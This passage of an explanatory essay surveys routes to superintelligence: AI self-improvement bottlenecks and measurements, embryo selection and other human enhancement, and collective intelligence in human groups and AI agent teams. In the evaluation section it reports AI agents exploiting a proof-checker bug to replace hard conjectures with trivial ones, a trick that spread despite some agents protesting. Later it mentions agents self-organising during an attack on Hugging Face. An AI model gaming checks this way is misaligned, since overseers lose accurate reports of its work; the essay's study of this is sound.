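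Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: 50 per cent for better software alone, 65 per cent for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80 per cent for making more chips. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative reasoning, and they assume that AI has already taken over the research. The most likely loop, making more chips, is also slow because it depends on building factories.

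### Bottlenecks and what might relieve them

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence, each with possible ways round it. One is that research gets harder, which is Thorstad's second reason. They consider how much each of the seven matters an open question.

A shortage of training data could also limit AI development. The supply of good text is growing more slowly than the models trained on it, and by one estimate developers will run out within this decade. Training a model on its own raw output can make it worse. But a model can use extra computing power to improve its answers, and developers can train the next model on the improved answers. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in much this way. The method works well when a computer can recognise a better answer, as it can in chess, but nobody knows how well it will work for tasks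 such as writing a constitution, where better answers are harder to recognise.

The third bottleneck is money and materials. If investment in AI hardware keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, an industry that spent $100 billion this year would spend about $10 trillion in five years, and several times the world's current annual output in ten. So this growth has to end, perhaps soon. Growing revenue from AI could postpone the end, and more efficient chips and software could reduce its effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A shortage of money could therefore keep AI from getting much better while existing AI becomes extremely cheap.

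Today's methods may also prove insufficient. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that large neural networks trained to predict text, with some further training, will not reach human level without additions. Such systems still can't keep learning after training the way people do, and they struggle to make sound decisions in changing surroundings. Developers may solve these problems one at a time, as they have solved others, or may need an entirely new approach. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects new approaches to keep arriving. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his picture of technology as a cascade of S-curves, in which each technology levels off and a steeper one takes over. This picture fits the history of computing quite well, but a successor may not be ready when neural networks level off.

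The abstraction barrier is the bottleneck most directly related to the quality of thought. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, suspects that AI systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern AI system trained only on text from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. This is probably true, but a person who had read only the same books couldn't do it either. Humans took about three centuries to get from Galileo to Einstein, using telescopes and experiments. A fair test would also give the AI system instruments and time to use them.

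If the barrier is real, learning through direct interaction with the world might overcome it, and large groups of AI systems might surpass human organisations even if no single system surpassed the best people. New concepts would still need testing against reality, so AI would improve at the speed of experimental science, which is much slower than that of computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a milder version of this problem for AI research, where AI researchers may have to wait for the computing power their experiments need.

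Developers also need to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Benchmarks already stop being useful quickly, and there are no human answers to compare with above the human level. AI systems also learn to exploit flaws in automatic scoring. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but could not stop the cheating.

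AI systems can help write new tests and catch cheating. Developers could instead measure progress on open scientific problems, but results there are rare, so feedback would be slow. Evaluation is hardest in areas such as politics or long-term planning, where even experts can't agree on what a good answer looks like. AI may therefore far surpass people in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but stay close to human level elsewhere, which would fall short of strong superintelligence.

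The last bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown. Serious accidents, misuse or widespread job losses could lead governments to restrict AI development, though economic and military rivalry discourages them from doing so. Genewein and colleagues consider effective international coordination elusive and perhaps unrealistic. A slowdown would delay strong superintelligence, and could prevent it if it lasted, but it would not change what the technology is capable of.

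### Evidence from current systems

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to measure how strong the feedback is today. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

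The first number, the return to research, is the growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms divided by the growth in research effort. The second is the percentage increase in effective research effort when AI capability rises by 1 per cent. The third is the percentage increase in capability when the algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the figure has been roughly 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent compound to about 2.4 times the original productivity, and gains of 15 per cent to about four times. So AI is speeding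 up AI research, but not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The effect has recently been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms are improving range from about threefold to tenfold a year, which changes the estimated return to research by a factor of two. No public figures exist for how much computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

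The index does not show runaway growth. According to an Epoch data insight from September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is faster than before 2024, but the pace has stayed fairly steady since then. This steady rise is consistent with feedback that is still below the threshold, although scoring the same systems differently could turn the straight line into a curve.

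METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model. By May 2026, METR had added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR can't tell how far above 16 hours the horizon is, because its longest tasks take a person about that long.

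Adding longer tasks would fix the measurement, but it still wouldn't measure superintelligence. Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve far harder problems. A benchmark of tasks that people can do has a top score, and a system that reaches it has caught up with people on those tasks.

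Progress can also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. Even progress in the narrow capabilities could come in bursts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would halve and then stop falling. If software already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential, more intelligence can at most double the software's speed on that chip.

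Extrapolation has gone badly wrong before, sometimes with very similar curves. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, after studying the growth of coal production, expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Thorstad notes that a well-known 1960 model of world population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The model fitted the past well, but population growth slowed. Fisher and Severini conclude that forecasts about advanced AI depend heavily on beliefs about how technology develops over the long run, and that technical expertise alone can't settle them.

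Current trends make it unlikely that AI will stall well below the human level at checkable work such as programming and mathematics, and the falling cost of computing makes cheap, plentiful AI labour likely even if capability stops rising. These trends are much weaker evidence about strong superintelligence, because progress may level off soon after accelerating, or speed up after slowing when AI takes over another part of the research. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the progress curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out that an intelligence explosion is under way. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, so that outsiders could at least see whether those times are getting shorter.

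## What more intelligent individuals could add

Even if AI levels off near the human level, individuals could become more capable. Parents might have children with a genetic advantage, adults might use drugs or implants, and almost anyone can work with an AI system. These routes differ greatly in how much they could add and how soon.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic collects eggs, fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for a few days. It takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence. The estimates come from studies that compare the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score and tries the next highest if the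 pregnancy fails.

IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Compared with a random embryo from the same parents, the expected gain is:

gain in IQ points = i × 0.71 × b × 15

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo should outscore the average one, and it depends only on the number of embryos. The 0.71 is there because embryos from the same parents vary less in their scores than unrelated people do. The accuracy of the score, b, is the difference in ability, in standard deviations, between two siblings whose scores are one standard deviation apart.

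The best-known estimates come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples and calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. The post calls 7.5 conservative because siblings' IQs vary by 7 to 11 points, but part of that variation is not genetic, so no score can select for it. In the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 points means that b is 0.71. For b to be that high, genetic effects would have to explain half of all differences in IQ, and the score would have to capture all of those effects.

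| Embryos | Value of i | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain if b is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 12.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 15.5 points |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much, because each new one is less likely than the last to beat the best so far. *How to Make Superbabies*, which favours far more powerful methods, describes the gains as nearly flat after about 40 embryos.

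### What current scores deliver

The last column of the table is close to the best published result. The developers of a commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on 736 pairs of American children. Comparing siblings is essential because, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, some early scores partly reflected how well off families were, which doesn't help in choosing between embryos from one family.

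Among the British siblings, b was 0.36. But the test had only 13 questions, and people who took it twice often got rather different scores. After correcting for this, the developers put b at 0.46 for the British siblings and 0.41 for the American children, or about 0.45 overall. The correction is standard, and it makes sense if the aim is to raise ability rather than the score on one short test. Without it, the gain from ten embryos falls from 7.3 points to 5.8.

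The developers keep part of their method secret for commercial reasons. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting their paper because of this, and the journal's editor acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the score's accuracy. Still, progress has been fast. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* describes an earlier simulation in which the best of ten embryos gained only 3 points.

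*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from selecting among ten embryos at no more than about 6 IQ points, and notes that this is less than the 8 points by which one person's scores typically differ between two tests. Parents would have no way to notice such a gain in their own child. But over thousands of children the random differences in scores average out and the gain remains, so the comparison matters much less for a country than for a family.

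Much of the potential gain disappears during IVF, because couples typically get about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients. A score expected to add about 3 points when choosing among ten embryos would have added 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other. If the same share were lost today, a 7-point gain would shrink to between one and two points. Most parents also do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, partly because they consider the risk of disease, as Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, discusses in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*

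### Repeated selection and editing

Selecting once can only find the best child two people might have had anyway. Iterated embryo selection would go further by fitting many generations into a few years. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, select again, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that each round might take six months or less. Ten rounds would then take about five years, whereas ten ordinary generations take about 250. If every round added 11.5 points, the total would be 115.

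Nobody can do iterated embryo selection yet. The main obstacle, according to the EA Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Researchers have bred live mice from sperm-like cells made this way, but human cells are harder to work with. In an essay, Gwern estimates a cost of $1 million to $100 million and warns that the method may remain unavailable for decades.

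The total would also fall short of 115 points. Selection uses up the genetic variation it works on, and the score would become less accurate with each round. Most of the variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with the variants that affect intelligence, and every round of reproduction separates some of these pairs. Adding up the effects of variants works well for people alive today, but nobody has ever carried anything like the combinations that ten rounds would produce, and some of the effects might cancel out or do harm.

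Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. *Embryo Editing* points out that every embryo can receive the same edits, so a failed implantation matters little, whereas in selection it can mean losing the only good embryo. But an editor has to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, because changing a variant that is only correlated with them does nothing. Each variant adds very little, so a large gain would take many edits, any of which might damage the cell. Anomaly, whose company sells the rival method, embryo selection, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away".

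### Objections to choosing children's genes

Embryo screening for IQ can cost up to $50,000, which puts it out of most people's reach. Tech elites in particular are taking it up, according to the historian Emily Klancher Merchant, quoted by UC Davis. The genetic scores used in screening also work less well for people whose ancestors were not European. The commercial score kept about 66 per cent of its predictive strength among African Americans, and perhaps 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though that sample was small. Because screening is expensive and works best for people of European descent, it could widen existing inequalities.

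Critics also bring up eugenics, which twentieth-century governments used to justify sterilising people they considered unfit. Defenders reply that parents now make the choice themselves. This answers the charge of state coercion, but parents may still feel they have to screen their embryos once other parents do.

Iterated selection and editing raise much greater safety worries than a single round of selection, which produces a child the couple could have had by chance. The developers of the commercial score found that children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and no more symptoms of autism, which is reassuring about gains of a few points but provides little evidence about gains of a hundred. The first children with such large gains would be experimental subjects who had not consented, and some harms might appear only in middle age.

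Iterated selection would also weaken the genetic tie between parents and children, and scientists would create and discard whole generations of embryos. *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* introduces a paper in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls the practice "in vitro eugenics".

### Implants and drugs

According to the reading-group summary *SRG 4*, Bostrom's book is sceptical about brain implants as a route to superintelligence. Surgery is dangerous, eyes and ears already take in information very quickly, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Copying knowledge from one brain to another looks infeasible because each brain stores ideas in its own way. Implants do help some patients a great deal, for instance by letting paralysed people communicate. The best evidence of a direct effect on thinking concerns memory. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) gave small pulses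 to 25 epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains, at moments when they seemed likely to forget a word, and this raised their chance of recalling it later by about 15 per cent. This result is useful for people with poor memories, but it is far from raising general intelligence in healthy people.

Drugs do little to improve cognitive performance in healthy people. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled controlled trials and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved scores on cognitive tests by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, and modafinil by about 0.1. On an IQ scale, these would be about three and two points. The trials mostly measured performance on particular tasks soon after a dose, so they don't show that anyone became more intelligent in a lasting way.

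### People working with AI

At many tasks, a person with an AI system is already more capable than the person alone, but it is less clear whether the person adds anything to the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and pairs of the two. On average, the pairs did better than the people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did relatively well at creating things, such as text, and badly at making decisions.

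Suppose an AI system gets 90 per cent of diagnoses right and a doctor gets 70 per cent. If the doctor overrules the AI in a fifth of cases, chosen more or less at random, the pair gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 per cent right. If the doctor overrules the AI in exactly the cases it gets wrong, and is right in 70 per cent of them, the pair gets 97 per cent right. So the pair can do better than either alone, but only if the doctor can tell when the AI is mistaken.

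Benefiting from a more capable adviser is difficult in practice. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those with ordinary reference sources scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90. The cases were already summarised, unlike those of real patients, so the experiment probably overstates how well GPT-4 would diagnose in a clinic. But it does show that doctors can have access to a better diagnostician and barely improve their own diagnoses.

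These experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. As AI improves, it becomes the stronger partner in more tasks, and people add less. People can still help where AI lacks judgement. For example, a good scientist might have redirected the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested while their results could still be saved. If AI progress levels off while its abilities are still uneven, such partnerships could stay valuable for a long time.

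### What higher ability is worth

Shulman and Bostrom cite evidence linking measured ability to patents, scientific eminence and national economic growth. The link seems to hold even among very able people. *SRG 4* mentions research by Robertson and colleagues, who found that differences in mathematical ability within the top 1 per cent still predict differences in later careers.

Links between intelligence and later success can be misleading, because able children often have richer parents and better schools. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem. In the UK Biobank data, a sibling whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 standard deviations more family income. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so it would move a family at the median income up four or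 five percentiles. This is consistent with Grace's modest estimates of how much a high IQ raises earnings.

The benefit to science could be larger than the benefit to the individual. About 1.35 people in 1,000 have an IQ above 145. If everyone's IQ rose by 7.5 points, the most that Gwern's essay expects from ordinary embryo selection, the figure would be about 6.2 in 1,000, or 4.6 times as many. A country that depends on such people for its major discoveries might then make many more discoveries. But Gwern doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF, and at that rate the group would grow by only about a third. The number of laboratories and research posts would have to grow too.

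Income is also a poor measure of what society gains. Someone who gets a well-paid job because of higher ability may only have taken it from somebody else, while a scientist who discovers a new drug earns a tiny part of its value.

None of this evidence extends to people far beyond today's best. An IQ score is a ranking. A score of 190 means roughly one person in a billion, and a score of 220 would mean one in more than a quadrillion, far more people than have ever lived. Even if iterated selection could produce someone with an IQ of 220, we couldn't infer from the score what that person could do. They might be as far ahead of von Neumann as he was of his colleagues, or only a little better than he was. They would also still have one body and a limited working day, so they could master any field they chose but not all of them at once.

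### Twenty years to grow up

A child born from an embryo selected today would finish a doctorate in the 2050s. The foundation that wants a perennial wheat would have completed its 25-year programme by then. Embryo selection can therefore help only with problems that will still matter in a generation. Iterated selection would take even longer because someone has to invent it first. Drugs and AI partners can help adults straight away, but the drugs add little.

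Timing matters most to people who fear AI. In *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought that iterated selection and running simulated human brains on computers might be the only two ways to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of getting safe AI before unsafe AI. But it could not tell whether the odds would get better or worse. More intelligent people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build it sooner, because the work of making AI powerful is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe.

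A halt to AI development would remove much of that second worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and they see enhancing human intelligence as a promising use of the time. They think today's researchers are not good enough to make a superintelligence safe, but that more intelligent successors might be.

The usual reply is that the halt is the hard part. If scientists need ten years to make iterated selection work and the children need another 25 to become researchers, the halt has to last until the 2060s in every country able to build advanced AI. Governments that managed this would already have removed the immediate danger and given ordinary researchers 35 more years to work on safety. If the halt failed after ten years, the first enhanced children would be newborns. Supporters can answer that a halt needs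 a goal, because an indefinite ban is hard to defend, and that 35 more years may not help researchers who lack the ability to solve the problem. These are reasons to start on enhancement once a halt is in place, but they don't make the halt easier to achieve.

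## What larger and better-organised groups could add

Embryo selection would take a generation to have an effect, but an organisation can change how its staff work together within months, and the owner of an AI system can run more copies of it within hours. Collective intelligence is the problem-solving ability of a group as a whole, whether its members are people, AI systems or both. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats institutions as historical examples of intelligences that routinely outperform individuals. A hospital, for instance, can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works in it.

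### Where a group's advantage comes from

Part of the hospital's advantage is division of labour. A surgeon and a pharmacist each have time to learn one job well, but not both. Groups also pool information. Members of a quiz team know different things, and someone who has mastered a technique can usually teach it faster than a colleague could work it out.

When many people estimate the same quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their guesses cancels part of the error. In a 1924 experiment described by AI Impacts, the average of several people's guesses at an object's weight was better than individual guesses, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. A group can also search in parallel. Ten chemists can try ten approaches at once, and the group succeeds if any of them works.

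In most of the older experiments that AI Impacts collected, groups did better than individuals. In one from 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals did, partly because more people were trying. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it. But group members also corrected one another. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

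The advantage of groups over individuals varied with the task. In a 1938 study, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, groups again beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

### What groups lose

Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so members of a large group who all talk to one another have little time for anything else. Managers reduce the number of conversations, but they pass on only a summary of what each part of the organisation knows. Members also duplicate one another's work, as when two laboratories run the same unsuccessful experiment because neither published it.

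Shared mistakes are a further loss, because errors cancel only if people make different ones. Suppose n people are equally accurate, and r is the correlation between their errors:

number of independent opinions the group is worth = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between members' errors, r, is 0.25, ten people are worth about three independent opinions and a hundred people are worth 3.9. No group, however large, is worth more than four. An organisation with a hundred advisers from the same school may therefore gain more by replacing a few of them with outsiders than by hiring a hundred more from that school.

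### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that groups have a similar factor. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks that, as AI Impacts recounts, included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. One factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in results, and its correlation with members' average intelligence was only about 0.15. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and when they shared the talking more evenly.

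Two papers disputed this in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data and found only weak support for a single factor. They pointed out that a few groups that made little effort on any task could create the appearance of one. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people and found nearly the opposite of Woolley's result. Individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and taking turns to speak had no detectable effect.

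Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 samples. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. This is by far the largest of the studies, although some of its authors had a stake in the original claim. It is good evidence that organisation matters, but it doesn't show that good organisation can replace able members. The groups were small and worked together for a few hours at most, so we can infer little from any of these results about a research institute.

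### Forecasting teams and AI mediators

Forecasting is a cleaner test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In the first year of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, teams were 23 per cent more accurate than people who worked alone, according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues used the same tournament to compare teams with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. More than 2,400 people made forecasts about 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of people's forecasts. But the teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for systematic bias. Part of the gain came from better arithmetic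 alone, since the team members knew no more than before. Such adjustments take few resources and are available now, but they cannot reduce the error that remains after the best use of the available information.

AI can also help people reach agreement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the "Habermas Machine" in experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Members of a small group write their views on a political question. The system drafts several possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and presents the one predicted to have the most support. The members then criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

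Later projects have tried to include far more people in one discussion. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them, far more than a town meeting could handle. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. But neither this project nor the earlier one measured whether the groups reached better answers. People can agree on a mistake, and a mediator that looks for the statement with the widest support won't necessarily detect it.

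### Work that many copies cannot share

With AI, a group can grow far beyond the number of people anyone could hire. Suppose a project would take one worker ten years, and one of those years consists of steps that each depend on the step before. Any number of workers can share the other nine years equally. With n workers:

years needed = 1 + 9/n

However many workers join, the project takes at least a year, so unlimited copies make it at most ten times faster. This assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose instead that each extra worker adds 0.01 years (about four days) of meetings and checking to the project.

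| Workers | Years if coordination is free | Years if each extra worker adds four days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Thirty workers are about the best number here, and a thousand take longer than one.

Faster workers raise the limit on how much a group can speed up the project. If every copy thinks ten times as fast, the year of dependent steps takes about five weeks, and the project can finish up to a hundred times sooner than it would with one ordinary worker. But this helps only if the steps consist of thinking rather than waiting for a physical process, such as wheat growing.

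Real work rarely divides into equal parts either. *SquidAgent* (2026), a system that decides when to split work among AI agents, starts from the fact that a shared job isn't finished until the slowest worker is done. If a job has three parts that take 10, 20 and 60 minutes, one agent would need 90 minutes, and three agents would still need 60, plus any time they spend coordinating.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

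*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with 260 combinations in all. On financial analysis, where members can study different parts of a question, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On web browsing, teams whose members sent messages directly to one another did 9.2 per cent better. On a planning game in which each step restricts the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent.

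Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. The model did, however, correctly predict the best type of team for 87 per cent of new cases.

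Each team in these tests had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. This is the right comparison for a company with a fixed budget, but it can't show what a team could do with a hundred times the budget, which is what people usually have in mind when they imagine a million AI scientists.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two different agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones across seven benchmarks. This is less surprising given the formula for independent opinions, by which sixteen identical agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate, from a small trial, whether more agents would still add independent evidence or the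 team has reached a fixed limit.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while the amount of text they processed grew with the square of their number. On abstract algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 27 per cent as the team grew from one agent to eight. That model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than today's best.

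Coordination problems can waste resources even when a project succeeds. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes a large team of agents that translated a textbook into proofs a computer can check. Around half of the input text went to agents that were abandoned early because of technical problems. Later, many agents sat idle, waiting for others to finish results they needed. The success rate rose after the researchers added agents to clear out old tasks and work out which results depended on which.

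Teams sometimes do much better than one agent. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents explored how to program a robot to make toast. Four agents working in parallel scored 92.2 in 4.9 hours, while a single agent with a larger budget scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. With a different AI system, two agents only matched the score of one, but in 9.2 hours instead of 14.2. This is only one task, and it suits a team because several agents can try things at once and share what they learn.

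### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in an 88-hour run. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, gives most of the credit to the model. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* quotes him as saying that he would not attribute even 10 per cent of the credit to the use of many agents. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't checked because such runs are expensive.

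Anthropic's results with Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI also reports, fit this account. The largest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up when given more time. On this evidence, large teams mainly save time. However, in a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley, teams scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and one task was finished only by a team. The paper covers just a few examples, so it remains unclear how often teams can do things that an individual with enough time cannot.

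Toby Ord estimates that λ, which measures the gains from extra researchers in the growth equation, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is close to economists' estimates for people. At these values, a hundred agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but use 4 to 10 times as much computing power for the same result.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam doubts that adding more agents adds much intelligence. He argues that a team's ability to solve harder problems grows at best logarithmically with its size, so each tenfold increase in agents brings the same gain as the last or a smaller one. If a hundred agents scored ten points more than one agent on some test, a billion agents would score at most 45 points more than one. He contrasts this with a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues, who assume that doubling research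 labour makes AI software improve 2.6 times as fast. Ten doublings would make it improve 14,000 times as fast under that assumption, but only 32 to 128 times as fast under Ord's range.

Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like. The models have also changed. According to Brown, earlier ones had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents distracted them. OpenAI now trains some models in groups. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams without being told to. *The Dot and the Swarm*, a management scholar's piece in One Useful Thing, retracts his earlier view that people would have to design the organisation of AI teams with great care. Experiments from 2025 may therefore understate what newer teams can do, though training can't remove steps that have to happen in order.

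### A superintelligence with human-level members

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI collectives could far exceed the human level even if no member does. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence. Such a group could be a fully automated company or a market in which AI systems trade services.

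Genewein and colleagues also expect AI groups to coordinate better than people. A human chief executive can talk to only a few staff and must reach the rest through layers of managers, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Copies of one system could also share the same goals. But they note that the gains of today's AI groups often come from parallel work rather than specialisation, because the "specialists" are usually one general model with different instructions. They leave open whether groups of near-identical systems can achieve more than that.

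The claim depends more on the members' speed than on their number. The test for superintelligence is to beat tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years, and Genewein and colleagues add that the system should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Thirty thousand experts have already divided the work as far as they can, so most of the time they need probably goes on steps that must happen in order. Adding a million members at human speed would hardly shorten those steps. Thirty thousand members as able as the experts but ten times as fast would do the same thinking in one year, although any experiments would take as long as before.

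A larger group can also make up for less able members on some problems. Suppose a good mathematician has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the idea a proof needs. A million independent attempts then have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and ten million are almost certain to. This works only if the group can pick out the right answer from millions of wrong ones, for example with a proof checker, and only if the attempts differ. If every member lacks a concept the proof needs, the chance is zero and adding members does not help.

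Genewein and colleagues are probably right about problems that are easy to divide and whose answers are easy to check, provided that fast copies become cheap. The evidence does not yet support their claim for virtually all tasks, which is what their definition requires.

A commenter on the AI Impacts page argues that companies are not superintelligences, because people can spot their mistakes. A company's share price often rises when it finally dismisses a chief executive whose mistakes many people had noticed for years. Nobody can spot a top chess program's mistakes like that, because a move that looks wrong to a grandmaster probably has a good reason behind it. An AI collective could likewise do the work of a whole industry and still make errors that one competent outsider would notice, in which case it would be very capable but not a strong superintelligence.

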